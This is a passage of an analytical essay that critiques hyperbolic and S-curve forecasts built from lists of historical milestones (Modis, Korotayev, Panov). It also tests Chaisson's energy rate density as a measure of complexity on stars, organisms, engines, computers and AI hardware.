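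His data do not show the decline. The last five gaps on his list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap on the list is longer than the one before. The bell curve falls only in the part that has no milestones yet. In 2002 Modis placed the peak between two milestones, at about 1990, and the same interpolation on the new fit puts it at about 2015. Because the peak moved about 25 years in 23 years, it looks more like a result of when the curve was fitted than a feature of history.

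### What an R² of 0.999 is worth

Korotayev fits the logarithms of the numbers, which makes an R² of 0.999 close to automatic, although it would be extraordinary for most historical data. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 100 years to 1,000 is as long as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. The gaps on the Modis–Kurzweil list run from 45 years to 6 billion, or about eight such steps, and any list that covers this range in order will produce a long, thin band of points. Even if every gap were either double or half the value on the curve, at random, R² would still be about 0.985.

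Large errors in the dates hardly show on a logarithmic plot. Panov puts the "oxygen crisis" at 1.5 billion years ago, whereas most geologists date the first great rise in oxygen to about 2.4 billion. This 900-million-year difference moves the point by a fifth of one step.

The fit is also a poor guide to the date of the singularity. Repeating it with the dates Korotayev prints gives 0.9989 for a singularity in 2029, as he found, but still about 0.998 for one in 2100. Nearly all the events happened thousands or billions of years ago, so moving the end point from 2029 to 2100 makes almost no difference to them, and the date depends on a handful of events since the Renaissance. Modis says his own forecasts also depend heavily on his six most recent milestones.

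The fact that a hyperbola fits the dates better than an exponential doesn't prove much either. The main rival explanation is that people remember more of the recent past, which also produces a hyperbola.

### A false singularity from a steady history

In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber suggests that his own series of turning points may only appear to speed up, because people and history books may give the same amount of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. He says this would explain why there has "never been a shortage of prophets" announcing that the end is near.

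Suppose that one important event happens every ten years and that all are equally important. A historian writing in 2000 has room for only a few of them and chooses them so that each chapter covers half as long a period as the one before.

| Event kept | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next event kept | Important events in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1,280 | 640 years | 64 |
| 1360 | 640 | 320 years | 32 |
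| 1680 | 320 | 160 years | 16 |
| 1840 | 160 | 80 years | 8 |
| 1920 | 80 | 40 years | 4 |
| 1960 | 40 | 20 years | 2 |

The gaps between turning points halve each time and converge on the year 2000. A historian who used the same rule in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500, although nothing sped up in either case.

Real lists tend to converge on a date a few decades after they were written, and a small change to the example reproduces this. Memory probably doesn't fade much for events within a person's own lifetime, so suppose the number of events remembered per year is 2/(a + 29), where a is their age in years. The historian of 2000 now remembers about two-thirds of the newest events and 2 percent of those a thousand years old, and the list follows Korotayev's formula exactly, with a singularity in 2029. The 29 was chosen to match Korotayev's date, so this doesn't prove that fading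 memory produced Modis's list. But a steady history with fading memory would fit the formula just as well as a history that accelerated.

Modis's 2002 method is uncomfortably close to the historian's rule. He took one milestone from each of a series of buckets that get steadily longer further into the past, so the gaps between milestones grow in the same way. He says he chose the buckets because the clusters were visible in the data, and perhaps they were, but the method would produce much the same pattern from a fairly even scatter of dates.

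The choice of events also shows signs of recency bias. The Russian version of Panov's list counts the collapse of the communist bloc and the spread of global information networks in 1991 as a twentieth revolution, on a level with the Cambrian explosion. In 2012 Modis described being told that Facebook belonged on his list, and he asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. But his 2026 list includes social media in the same milestone as AI.

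Modis concedes that fading memory alone could explain the crowding of his milestones, but he argues that the greatest events stay famous and that the few centuries that drive his forecasts are too short a time for one to be forgotten. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't address the opposite mistake of counting recent events that will look minor later. A single extra milestone after 1950 would change his curve a great deal.

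### How independent are the lists?

Korotayev had serious doubts about lists of this kind. The agreement between Panov and Modis changed his mind, though he still objects to many of the events and dates. Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work, and their references don't overlap. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

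Korotayev takes this as evidence that both men found the same law from different directions. It is at least as good evidence that the curve comes from how people pick events, since the two men picked largely different events and still got the same curve.

The sources are less independent than their references suggest. Panov took his human events from the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, who had both already argued that history was accelerating. Kapitza had proposed a shrink factor of 2.5 to 3.0. Panov presents his own 2.67 as confirmation of that figure, but it can't be independent confirmation because he drew on Kapitza's events. Kapitza also worked on the hyperbolic growth of population, which makes the link to von Foerster's curve weaker as a third piece of evidence. The English version of Panov's paper cites four articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which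 Modis also used, so Korotayev worked from the earlier Russian version to avoid the overlap. Panov and Modis still depended on the same geological timescale and much the same textbook view of which events were major.

Modis's 13 lists have a similar weakness. He compiled the last one himself after studying the other 12, partly because only Sagan's list covered the twentieth century. His own choices therefore have the most influence in the period that determines the forecast.

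Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reports that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a turning point near the middle of this century. According to Korotayev, however, neither the Australian, Graeme Snooks, nor the American, Kurzweil, calculated a singularity from the events. The Russian, Panov, did calculate one from them, and his result was 2004.

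Panov's curve fails a test in his own paper. Extended backwards, it implies that the chemistry leading up to life took 5 to 7 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. On Earth, that chemistry is estimated to have had less than 200 million years. Panov concluded that it must have happened on older planets and that life spread from there. That could be true, but it is equally reasonable to conclude that the curve doesn't hold outside the dates used to fit it.

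### What would count as a hit in the late 2020s

Taken literally, the hyperbola must fail in 2029, because the number of major events can't become infinite. It has probably failed already. Starting from the Internet in 1995, it predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the steam engine. Modis counts one in that time. A supporter could add others, such as CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and mRNA vaccines in 2020. But as with Christian's thresholds, without a rule fixed in advance, supporters can always find an event to fill a gap.

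In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis compares his forecasts with events. The exponential curve implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The S-curve did better, though not well. It put the next milestone at about 2033, and AI, which he counts as that milestone, came ten years early by his dating. He had suggested that the 2033 milestone would be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. When AI arrived first, he counted it alone and moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the milestone of about 2050.

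The S-curve makes one clearly testable prediction, that milestones will never be less than about 27 years apart, which is their spacing at the top of Modis's bell curve. A second change as large as AI by 2035 would refute it, if people could agree on what "as large" means.

AI has advanced very quickly in 2026, close to the dates that Korotayev calculated, but this doesn't confirm his calculation. The dates are based on fossils, stone tools, cities and steam engines, which provide no information about how AI works or how fast it should improve. Rapid progress also fits each of the competing theories. Someone who believes in the hyperbola can call it the final acceleration, Modis can call it the peak, and Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends on it.

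The forecasts of a slowdown assume that people do the inventing. Korotayev links the pace of change to the number of people, and Modis suggests that innovation will fall about 25 years after population growth does. If AI systems take over much of the inventing, the number of inventors could keep rising while the population levels off, which would remove the main reason to expect a slowdown. The hyperbola would still not be a reliable forecast, because the pace would then depend on chips, electricity and the difficulty of the remaining problems, and a list of dates doesn't measure any of these.

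## Energy rate density from galaxies to human society

Lists of turning points give dates but don't measure the things that appeared on those dates. Chaisson offers a measurement that anyone with the right figures can repeat. He divides the power flowing through a system by the system's mass:

Φm = P / M

With P in ergs per second and M in grams, the result is in erg/s/g, the unit he normally uses. One watt per kilogram equals 10,000 erg/s/g.

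### The Sun, a person and a brain

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its Φm is 2 erg/s/g, or 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A kilogram of the Sun releases about a ten-thousandth as much power as a kilogram of the human body.

The Sun scores so low because it burns its fuel extremely slowly. Hydrogen fuses only in the core, and even there, colliding nuclei rarely fuse. In 10 billion years the Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its hydrogen. If it released energy at a person's rate per kilogram, that tenth would last about a million years. Over the Sun's life, each kilogram of it releases more than 10,000 times as much energy as each kilogram of a person does in eighty years. Φm doesn't reflect this total because it measures only the rate of energy flow, not how long the flow lasts.

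*A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) calculates the human body's energy rate density for a 70 kg adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day. That is 11.3 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or 131 watts. Dividing by 70 kg gives 1.9 watts per kilogram, which Chaisson rounds to 20,000 erg/s/g. The same adult would use about 12,000 erg/s/g lying still without food, 30,000 fishing, 50,000 playing the violin, 80,000 cutting down a tree and 200,000 cycling.

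Chaisson thinks these differences reflect how complex the activities are. In a reply printed after Chaisson's chapter, Modis calls Φm the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity rigorously, but says nobody will accept that cycling is ten times as complex as playing the violin. The ratio in Chaisson's figures is only four, but Modis has a point, because cycling uses more energy by working large muscles hard, and a beginner and a virtuoso may burn much the same amount playing the violin.

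An adult brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1,350 grams, so its Φm is about 15 watts per kilogram, or 150,000 erg/s/g. It makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses at least a fifth of the body's energy at rest, mostly to keep its neurons electrically active. Chaisson warns that Φm does not measure intelligence, and his own figures show why. A mouse's brain has a Φm of about 100,000 erg/s/g, not far below a human's. The heart uses about 15 watts and weighs about 300 grams, so its Φm is about 500,000 erg/s/g, more than three times the brain's.

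### The ladder and where its numbers come from

Chaisson repeats the calculation for many systems in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2011) and in his other papers. The table gives typical values, with the power and mass used to calculate each one.

| System | Φm (erg/s/g) | Power counted | Mass counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 | Light and other radiation | Stars, gas and dark matter |
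| Sun | 2 | Light | The whole star |
| Earth | 75 | Absorbed sunlight | Lower atmosphere and top 30 metres of ocean |
| Plants, world average | 900 | Energy stored by photosynthesis | Living plants |
| Fish, amphibians and reptiles | About 4,000 | Energy use at rest | The body |
| Human body | 20,000 | Food | The body |
| Mammals, average | 40,000 | Energy use at rest | The body |
| Birds | 90,000 | Energy use, often while active | The body |
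| Human brain | 150,000 | The brain's energy use | The brain |
| Hunter-gatherers, 300,000 years ago | 30,000 | Food and fire | People |
| Early farmers, 10,000 years ago | 100,000 | Food, fire and work animals | People |
| Industrial societies, from 200 years ago | 500,000 | All food, fuel and electricity | People |
| Most developed countries today | 2,000,000 | All food, fuel and electricity | People |

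For the Milky Way, Chaisson divides the light of 30 billion Suns by the mass of 200 billion Suns, which gives 0.3 erg/s/g. Adding the dark matter around the visible galaxy raises the mass to about a trillion Suns and lowers the result to about 0.1 erg/s/g.

The plant figure starts from satellite estimates of growth. The world's plants make about 2 × 10¹⁷ grams of new matter a year, and each gram takes 1.7 × 10¹¹ ergs, so the total power is about 10²¹ ergs per second. Dividing by 1.2 × 10¹⁸ grams of living plants gives 900 ergs per second per gram. For particular kinds of plant, Chaisson scales this number by how efficiently they turn sunlight into chemical energy. Vegetation as a whole converts 0.1 percent, evergreen trees 0.6 percent and maize 2.5 percent, which gives 5,500 for evergreens and 22,500 for maize.

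These plant figures can't all be right. By his own account, forests make up about 90 percent of living plant mass. If plants average 900 overall, forests can't average more than about 1,000, yet he gives values over 5,000 for both evergreen and deciduous trees. The scaling would work only if every kind of vegetation had the same plant mass per square metre, and a forest has far more than a maize field.

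Biologists estimate an animal's energy use from the oxygen it consumes at rest, since each litre of oxygen releases about 4.8 kilocalories. These measurements are good, but they come from living animals, while the dates on Chaisson's graphs come from fossils. His 2011 summary gives animals a value of 40,000 and a date of 500 million years ago. That value is typical of mammals, which appeared about 300 million years later. The animals alive 500 million years ago were invertebrates and early fish, whose living relatives mostly score 10,000 or less. He also dates the plant average to 3 billion years ago, although it comes from modern vegetation and the first forests grew less than 400 million years ago.

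For a modern society, Chaisson divides the total energy people use per second by their total mass. When he made the calculation, about 7 billion people were using 18 trillion watts, or 2.6 kilowatts each. With an average body mass of about 50 kg, children included, that gives 500,000 erg/s/g. For earlier societies he relies on archaeology and on studies of present-day hunting peoples, so the figures are rough. His estimate for hunter-gatherers, for example, was 40,000 erg/s/g in 2011, 30,000 in 2012 and 40,000 again in 2015.

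He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles because he is interested in the flow of energy through the human social network. But only about 130 of those 2,600 watts pass through a person's body. The rest runs furnaces, engines, factories and lights, so he counts the energy they use but not their mass. By recent estimates, everything people have built weighs about a trillion tonnes. Including that mass would lower the figure for modern society to about 200 erg/s/g, below the average for plants.

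The Earth's position also depends on what Chaisson leaves out. He omits the rock because sunlight doesn't flow through it, which is sensible, but dividing the same sunlight by the mass of the whole planet would give 0.0002 erg/s/g, far below the Milky Way. For the galaxy, though, he includes dark matter, which gives off no light. Different boundaries would put both the Earth and human society in very different places in the ranking.

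### From a ratio to a measure of complexity

Power and mass can be measured, though some of the values are rough. That their ratio tracks complexity is an assumption, and testing it requires a separate way to judge how complex each system is. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, finds that Chaisson never compares Φm with another measure, which makes the argument circular. Chaisson's working definition of complexity already includes energy flow per unit mass, so by that definition a high Φm automatically means high complexity.

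Chaisson prefers energy to information as a measure of complexity, largely for practical reasons. Biologists have tried genome size, body form, the number of cell types and the links between species in an ecosystem, but they haven't agreed on any of these measures, and none applies to a star. Energy has a clear definition and standard units, and it flows through stars, animals and cities.

He also suspects that information is a kind of energy, though he says he can't prove it. Modis replies that this is easy to show, because information is proportional to entropy and entropy is heat divided by temperature, "which IS energy". This is wrong, because heat divided by temperature is measured in joules per kelvin, while energy is measured in joules. Storing and processing information takes energy, but that doesn't make information a kind of energy.

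Chaisson also rejects entropy production, the rate at which a system adds to the disorder around it. He considers entropy too abstract and too hard to measure, and he finds no sign in his data that systems maximise or minimise it. In practice the choice matters less than he suggests. A system in a steady state produces entropy at a rate roughly equal to its heat output divided by the temperature of its surroundings. Most living things and households have surroundings at similar temperatures, so entropy production per kilogram would rank them in much the same order as Φm.

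Chaisson's best argument for measuring complexity by energy rate density (Φm) is that no other quantity lets him put systems as different as galaxies and human societies on one graph. This makes Φm useful for comparing energy use, but a quantity can apply to everything without measuring complexity. Temperature, for example, applies to stars, animals and engines but isn't a measure of their complexity.

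Energy use can be a misleading measure of complexity when comparing rich countries. By Chaisson's figures, North Americans use about 12 kilowatts each and Europeans about 4.5, and Bahrain and Qatar are among the heaviest users. It is hard to believe that North American society is more than twice as complex as European society. Chaisson himself calls the most energy-intensive societies wasteful, but their waste raises their energy rate density. This is because many of his figures, as Solis points out, are for total energy, not just the part that does useful work.

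### Does energy flow drive evolution?

Chaisson also makes the stronger claim that systems within an optimal range of Φm survive, while those with too little or too much energy disappear. He calls this "non-random elimination" and applies it to stars and societies as well as living things. He adds that when more energy becomes available, systems that can handle a larger flow have the chance to become more complex, so a high Φm may itself be the trait that selection most often favours.

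Chaisson's idea of an optimal range differs from Alfred Lotka's 1922 proposal that evolution tends to maximise the total energy flowing through living systems. Chaisson finds no such maximum in his data. Plants, for instance, need sunlight, warmth and water, but too much of any of these harms them.

His best example is the spread of flowering plants. They appeared about 125 million years ago, grew faster than conifers and their relatives, and needed more nutrients. Their leaves also rotted faster, which enriched the soil and helped them grow faster still. Today they make up almost nine-tenths of land plants. Greater energy use was probably part of their advantage, but natural selection explains why a faster-growing plant can crowd out a slower one. The example doesn't show that the same process works on stars.

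Chaisson's account of stars is much weaker. As a star of ten solar masses fuses hydrogen, helium, carbon and then oxygen, its Φm rises from about 600 to 1,800, 2,600 and 4,000 erg/s/g before it explodes. Chaisson says that the Sun will be "nonrandomly eliminated from its population of stars" because it will never fuse carbon. But the Sun lasts about 12 billion years and the massive star about 50 million, so if survival is the test, the Sun does more than 200 times better.

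Chaisson could answer that massive stars leave more behind. When they explode, they scatter heavy elements into space, and later stars that form from the enriched gas can reach higher values of Φm. This is true, and he is right that the population of stars changes over time. But mass mainly determines Φm, and a new star doesn't inherit its mass from the star that enriched the gas. Chaisson accepts that stars have no genes, inheritance or competition. Without these, little remains of natural selection except that some stars last longer than others.

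A fair test of the optimal range would have to fix the range in advance, because otherwise survival would be used both to define the range and to confirm it. Physiologists can do this for a person, because they know roughly how little food a body can live on and how much heat it can get rid of. But those limits can only be used to predict when an individual will die. To test the claim about evolution, a researcher could measure how much energy per gram each of a group of related species uses, then predict which will do best when conditions change. If the species that used less energy per gram regularly did better when energy was plentiful, that would count against the idea that selection favours high Φm.

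Many successful animals use less energy than their relatives. Desert mammals have unusually low metabolic rates, which help them survive when food is scarce. Cold-blooded animals greatly outnumber warm-blooded ones in both species and individuals. Chaisson treats exceptions as part of the variation that evolution needs, and a few of them are no reason to reject a general trend. But if he counts high energy use as progress and low energy use as a useful adaptation, either result fits his theory.

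Chaisson's largest inference is that a single process drives the whole rise in energy rate density, but the rise doesn't require one. The Sun scores low because its fusion is slow, mammals score higher than reptiles because they keep themselves warm, and industrial societies score high because people burn fuel outside their bodies. All of these involve energy, as every physical process does, but they have separate causes. To show that a common process is also at work, Chaisson would need to predict something that the separate explanations don't.

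### Acceleration, S-curves and the singularity

According to Chaisson, energy rate density (Φm) has risen faster in living things than in stars and galaxies, and fastest in human culture. The Sun's value has roughly doubled in 5 billion years. By Chaisson's figures for societies, the doubling time was about 170,000 years from hunter-gatherers to early farmers, 4,000 years from farmers to industrial societies, and 100 years from industrial societies to today's most developed countries.

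The last of these doubling times is unreliable. In the 2011 paper, Chaisson lists industrial societies of 200 years ago at 2.7 kilowatts per person, but he gives the same figure for the world average at the time of writing. He seems to have put a modern average two centuries too early. He then compares it with the richest countries today, so the final step partly reflects the difference between the world average and rich countries. Energy use per person has certainly grown enormously since 1800, but these two figures don't show how fast.

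He also describes the trends for societies and machines as exponential because they form straight lines on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, and it would form a straight line only if the time axis were linear. On his graph, which measures time back from the present, a rising straight line means that growth keeps speeding up and becomes infinite today, whichever day "today" is. This is the same kind of curve as Korotayev's hyperbola, and it can't continue either.

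Chaisson sees the overall rise in energy rate density as the sum of many S-curves, with new kinds of system taking over as the growth of older ones levels off, so he doesn't expect any one kind to speed up forever. This describes the past reasonably well, but extending it into the future requires knowing what the next kind of system will be and when it will appear. Modis thinks the curves for societies and machines are already flattening, but Chaisson declines to extrapolate them.

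Not every system follows the pattern. The Sun's Φm will rise slowly for most of its life, jump from about 4 to more than 100 when it becomes a red giant, and fall to zero after its fuel runs out. Chaisson says that Φm levels off in systems that survive, without any noticeable decrease. The United States is a counterexample. Its energy use per person peaked in the 1970s and had fallen by about a fifth by the early 2020s, partly because cars, buildings and factories became more efficient. Personal computers, the internet and AI spread over the same period, so American society very likely became more complex while using less energy per person. If so, Φm does not always track complexity.

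Chaisson puts the technological singularity on the same curve. He uses "singularity" to mean a major evolutionary milestone, and he thinks one "is indeed near" because Φm is rising faster for machines than for people. But he places it in a long series with the first stars, the origin of life, multicellular organisms, the Cambrian explosion and language. He sees no evidence that it will be more fundamental than any of these, or that it will be the last.

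This helps correct the idea that all of cosmic history leads up to the present. But energy rate density doesn't measure how important a milestone is. On Chaisson's graph, the step from the Sun to plants is larger than the step from a human body to modern society, though that doesn't mean it mattered more to the things it affected. He also says that his data are not accurate enough to show whether machines will replace people, merge with them or live alongside them. Better measurements of power and mass wouldn't settle that, because they contain no information about what the machines can do or who controls them.

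## Energy rate density tested on microbes, engines and AI hardware

Machines are a good test of Chaisson's measure because their makers publish power and weight, and most people have some idea which machines are more complicated. Microbes are another good test because they appeared long before plants and animals and should therefore score low.

### Engines, jets and a hair dryer

Engines fit the theory well. By Chaisson's figures, early steam engines had a Φm of about 10,000 erg/s/g, Nikolaus Otto's 1878 engine had 40,000, a Daimler petrol engine of 1899 had 220,000, and the Wright brothers' 1903 engine had about 1 million. The jet engines of the Second World War reached 10 million. But engines are built to deliver power, and aircraft engines also have to be light, so the rise in Φm shows that engines got better at their job. They probably became more complex too, but these figures don't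 measure complexity separately.

Jets have the highest values of all. Chaisson gives 23 million for the Boeing 707 and 27 million for the 747-400, but the power and weight he prints for the 747 (110 megawatts and 180 tons) yield only about 7 million. He apparently took 110 megawatts as the output of each of its four engines. His values for five generations of American fighter aircraft rise from 26 million to 82 million. He calculates these by converting each engine's thrust at a standstill into power, at 500 watts per newton, so the series in effect ranks the aircraft by thrust-to-weight ratio.

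These values put jets far above any computer he lists. Chaisson accepts this, because a modern jet contains computers and much else. He also notices that insects, birds and aircraft each score high within their own category, and suggests that working in three dimensions is more complex. A simpler explanation is that staying in the air takes a lot of power. Fish also move in three dimensions, but the water holds them up, and they are among the lowest-scoring animals.

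A hair dryer shows the problem more clearly. It consists of a fan, a heating coil and a switch, yet one that uses 1,800 watts and weighs half a kilogram has a Φm of 36 million, which is higher than the 747's and more than a hundred times a laptop's. Chaisson might accept that a hair dryer ranks above a person, since he asks why any machine, "including vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers", should be less complex than the people who made it. But the hair dryer also ranks above other machines that are plainly more complicated.

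A car's Φm depends on how much fuel it is assumed to burn and over what period. Chaisson's typical car weighs 1.6 tons and burns a million kilocalories of petrol a day, which gives about 1 million erg/s/g over several hours of driving. A million kilocalories is about 120 litres of petrol, but an ordinary American car burns about 5 litres a day. Chaisson averages a person's food over 24 hours, and averaging 5 litres of petrol the same way gives the car a Φm of about 12,000 erg/s/g, the same as a person lying still.

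### Five computers

Chaisson's computers run from ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to a laptop.

| Computer | Power | Mass | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 50 kW | 8.5 US tons | 64,000 |
| UNIVAC, 1950s | 125 kW | 14.5 US tons | 95,000 |
| Cray-1, one cabinet, 1970s | 22 kW | Under 1 US ton | 320,000 |
| Desktop, 1990 | 250 W | 13 kg | 200,000 |
| MacBook laptop, about 2010 | 60 W | 2.2 kg | 280,000 |

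The values rise as far as the Cray-1, fall, and then partly recover. The laptop's value is still below that of a machine more than thirty years older. If you shuffled the five values at random, they would line up with the dates at least this well about one time in nine. Apart from ENIAC, he chose computers that he had used himself, which is not a reliable way to pick a sample.

He also says that the growth of Φm parallels Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every 18 months, and may even be the reason for it. But from ENIAC to the laptop, Φm rose by a factor of 4.4, doubling about every thirty years.

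In a later paper, Chaisson adds Φm values for the Titan supercomputer (500,000 or more) and the iPhone 4 (about 300,000). He remarks that the phone is about a hundred times faster than an old Cray supercomputer. The two machines have about the same Φm despite the difference in speed.

Even the phone's 300,000 is doubtful. It comes from dividing 4 watts, the rate at which the phone charges, by its mass of 130 grams. But a phone charges for only an hour or two a day. The battery holds about 5 watt-hours, so on one charge a day the phone averages 0.2 watts, or about 17,000 erg/s/g, slightly less than the human body. Chaisson also mentions 3 kilowatt-hours a month for wireless data, which averages about 4 watts too, but phone masts and data centres use most of that energy, and he doesn't count their mass.

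### AI hardware, from the chip to the building

Today's AI systems run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. NVIDIA lists its DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, at 14.5 kilowatts and 168 kilograms. That is 86 watts per kilogram, or a Φm of 860,000 erg/s/g. Another version uses the same power but weighs 123 kilograms because its power supplies sit elsewhere in the rack, which gives it a Φm of 1.2 million. Moving the power supplies out of the server raises Φm by more than a third, although the computing is the same.

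Large AI models usually run on whole racks, each with 72 GPUs linked as one machine. NVIDIA lists the power of its GB200 rack as about 120 kilowatts. iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* gives the same power for the next model, the GB300, and a weight of 3,000 pounds (1,360 kilograms). The current model is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA says is in full production. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack, and Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt* reports a weight of nearly two tons. The Vera Rubin value is less certain because a rack may use less power than its cooling can handle.

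A GB300 GPU uses up to about 1,400 watts, including its memory. Its two main pieces of silicon cover about 1,600 square millimetres and weigh about 3 grams.

Estimating the building's mass takes more guesswork. Supermicro's design fits 16 Vera Rubin racks, with their supporting equipment, into 5 megawatts. If the data centre provides 2 kilowatts per square metre of floor and weighs 1.5 tonnes per square metre, including foundations, generators and cooling plant, it weighs 3,750 tonnes. This could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the data centre's Φm would still be below the brain's 150,000.

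| What counts as the system | Power | Mass | Φm (erg/s/g) | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon of one GB300 GPU | 1.4 kW | 3 g | 5 billion | 30,000 times as high |
| DGX B300 box | 14.5 kW | 168 kg | 860,000 | 6 times as high |
| GB300 rack | 120 kW | 1,360 kg | 880,000 | 6 times as high |
| Vera Rubin rack | 227 kW | About 1,800 kg | 1.3 million | 8 times as high |
| Data centre with its building | 5 MW | 3,750 tonnes | 13,000 | One-eleventh |

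Depending on the boundary, AI hardware is either 30,000 times as complex as a brain or less than a tenth as complex.

Chaisson's rule is to separate an ordered system from its disordered surroundings, so he leaves out buildings and roads when he weighs a society, clothes when he weighs a person, and the body when he weighs a brain. This excludes the data centre's concrete, but it doesn't settle whether to weigh the chip or the rack, and that choice changes the energy rate density by a factor of more than 5,000. One reason to include the rack is that a GPU would overheat within seconds without its cooling. But a brain also needs a heart and lungs to work, and Chaisson doesn't include their mass when he weighs a brain.

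He also counts the electricity that runs computers twice, once in society's score and again in the computers' own.

### The Pentium II

The largest energy rate density in this debate is 10¹¹ erg/s/g, for the Pentium II, a home computer chip of the late 1990s. Solis quotes the figure from *Cosmic Evolution* and objects that it would make the chip far more complex than a brain.

The figure of 100 billion erg per second per gram looks about seventy times too high. A late Pentium II used about 27 watts, and its silicon weighed about 0.2 grams (roughly 120 square millimetres in area and 0.7 millimetres thick), which gives 1.4 billion. Getting 100 billion requires weighing only the top hundredth of a millimetre, where the transistors are. You could defend that as the working part of the chip, but a consistent comparison would then weigh only the working parts of everything else too.

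The measure still fails after the correction, since 1.4 billion is about 9,000 times the brain's value. A worse problem is that a GB300 GPU, built after more than 25 years of further progress in chip design, has about 28,000 times as many transistors as the Pentium II (208 billion versus 7.5 million), but its Φm is only about three times as high.

### Thrift and software

Suppose two chips weigh 10 grams each and do the same calculation in the same time, one using 100 watts and the other 50. Their energy rate densities are 100 million and 50 million erg per second per gram, so the more efficient chip counts as half as complex. Yet it may well be more intricate, because engineers often save power by adding circuits, such as those that turn off idle parts of the chip.

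Solis blames problems of this kind on Chaisson's use of total energy instead of free energy. Switching to free energy wouldn't help much here. Under the strict physical definition, electricity is almost entirely free energy, so the scores would stay the same. Solis uses the term more narrowly, to mean the energy that does useful work, excluding the part lost as heat. Under that definition the two chips would score the same, so better design still wouldn't raise a chip's score.

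NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks do about ten times as much computing per watt as the previous generation, according to Particle.news. Each rack also draws more power, so it does roughly nineteen times as much computing, but its Φm rises by less than 50%. If an operator ran the new rack at the old rack's speed to save electricity, it would need about 12 kilowatts and its Φm would be about 67,000, less than half the brain's.

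Chaisson acknowledges that each transistor now needs less power, but replies that Φm still rose because computers shrank even faster than their power use fell. That holds from ENIAC to the Cray-1, but his own table shows no clear rise after that. In any case, a trend across many machines doesn't explain why, of two otherwise similar chips, the one that uses less power should count as simpler.

For AI, software is an even bigger problem for Φm than energy efficiency. A rack uses about the same power whether it runs a trained language model or the same network filled with random numbers. Φm is therefore about the same for both, even though the trained model can write a working program and the random one produces gibberish. The measure leaves out what the network gains from training, which is nearly everything that makes AI a candidate for the next step in complexity.

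Φm also depends on whether a machine is on. Chaisson says a computer that is off has a lot of structure but no energy rate density. He thinks structure and function both contribute to Φm, and that it is probably impossible at present to work out how much each contributes. In practice, structure that isn't using energy doesn't increase Φm.

### Bacteria and plankton

Solis found some of the worst cases for the theory in Chaisson's own book. *Azotobacter*, a common soil bacterium, can reach about 10 million erg/s/g, and *E. coli* about 1 million. The single-celled paramecium, which has a nucleus and a much more elaborate structure, has about 10,000, and the average plant has 900. *Azotobacter*'s peak rate is nearly seventy times that of a human brain and eleven times that of a GB300 rack. Bacteria in poor surroundings can fall to about 1, below the Sun's rate.

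Chaisson suggests that *Azotobacter* makes up for its bursts of activity with long periods as a dormant spore. Solis replies that *E. coli* doesn't form spores, while plants can spend years as seeds. Chaisson also points out that a small cell has a large surface area for its volume and must do all the work of living by itself. Both are good reasons for a bacterium to use energy quickly, but they are also reasons to think that size and way of life affect Φm at least as much as complexity does.

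Chaisson gives microscopic algae and other simple plant-like life about 1,000 erg/s/g, which puts them below trees and flowers. In a broader check, *Life's Energy and Information* (Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li, 2020) found that this figure is actually his average for all plants, and most plant mass is wood, which uses almost no energy. The paper compares dividing by the mass of wood to working out a bird's energy use per kilogram of nest.

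They then did the calculation for phytoplankton, the drifting algae of the oceans, which have no wood. Phytoplankton take in about 100 billion tonnes of carbon a year, but their living mass contains only about 1.3 billion tonnes. That works out at about 10 watts per kilogram, or 100,000 erg/s/g, which is a hundred times Chaisson's figure and the same as their value for the brain of a healthy young adult. Direct measurements on microbes also gave no sign that simple organisms use less energy per gram than later ones. Most living things fall between 10,000 and 100,000 erg/s/g, whenever they evolved.

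This is the most serious evidence against Φm as a record of biological progress, because it removes the lowest values for living things from the graph. It also shows that Chaisson draws boundaries inconsistently, since he includes a tree's wood but leaves out a city's buildings, although both are mostly structural material that living things have put up. Leaving out the wood would raise the value for plants to about 10,000.

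Makarieva and colleagues do find some support for a smaller claim, that the higher metabolism of mammals may help them win resources. On the mainland, where lizards compete with mammals, a typical lizard population uses less than a tenth as much energy per square metre as a typical mammal population. On islands with few mammals, lizards use about as much as mammals do elsewhere. Chaisson's ideas about selection would suggest such an advantage, but winning a competition for food doesn't make an animal more complex.

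### Solis's general critique and Chaisson's replies

Solis, a physician, uses a medical test to illustrate the circularity in Chaisson's argument. A doctor who invents a test for heart attacks can't show that it works by counting every positive result as a heart attack. Chaisson does much the same when he concludes that a chip is more complex than a brain because its Φm is higher. He could have compared Φm with other measures of complexity, of which the physicist Seth Lloyd has listed more than forty.

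Solis also doubts that chips, cars and aircraft are complex systems. He lists seven traits common to such systems, including self-organisation, adaptation and behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts, and suggests requiring at least five. Ordinary machines fail this test because engineers arrange every part and design the whole to behave predictably. AI models are harder to classify, because training adjusts their connections without an engineer setting each one, and their abilities often surprise the people who built them. By Solis's criteria, a model might count as a complex system even though the chips it runs on don't.

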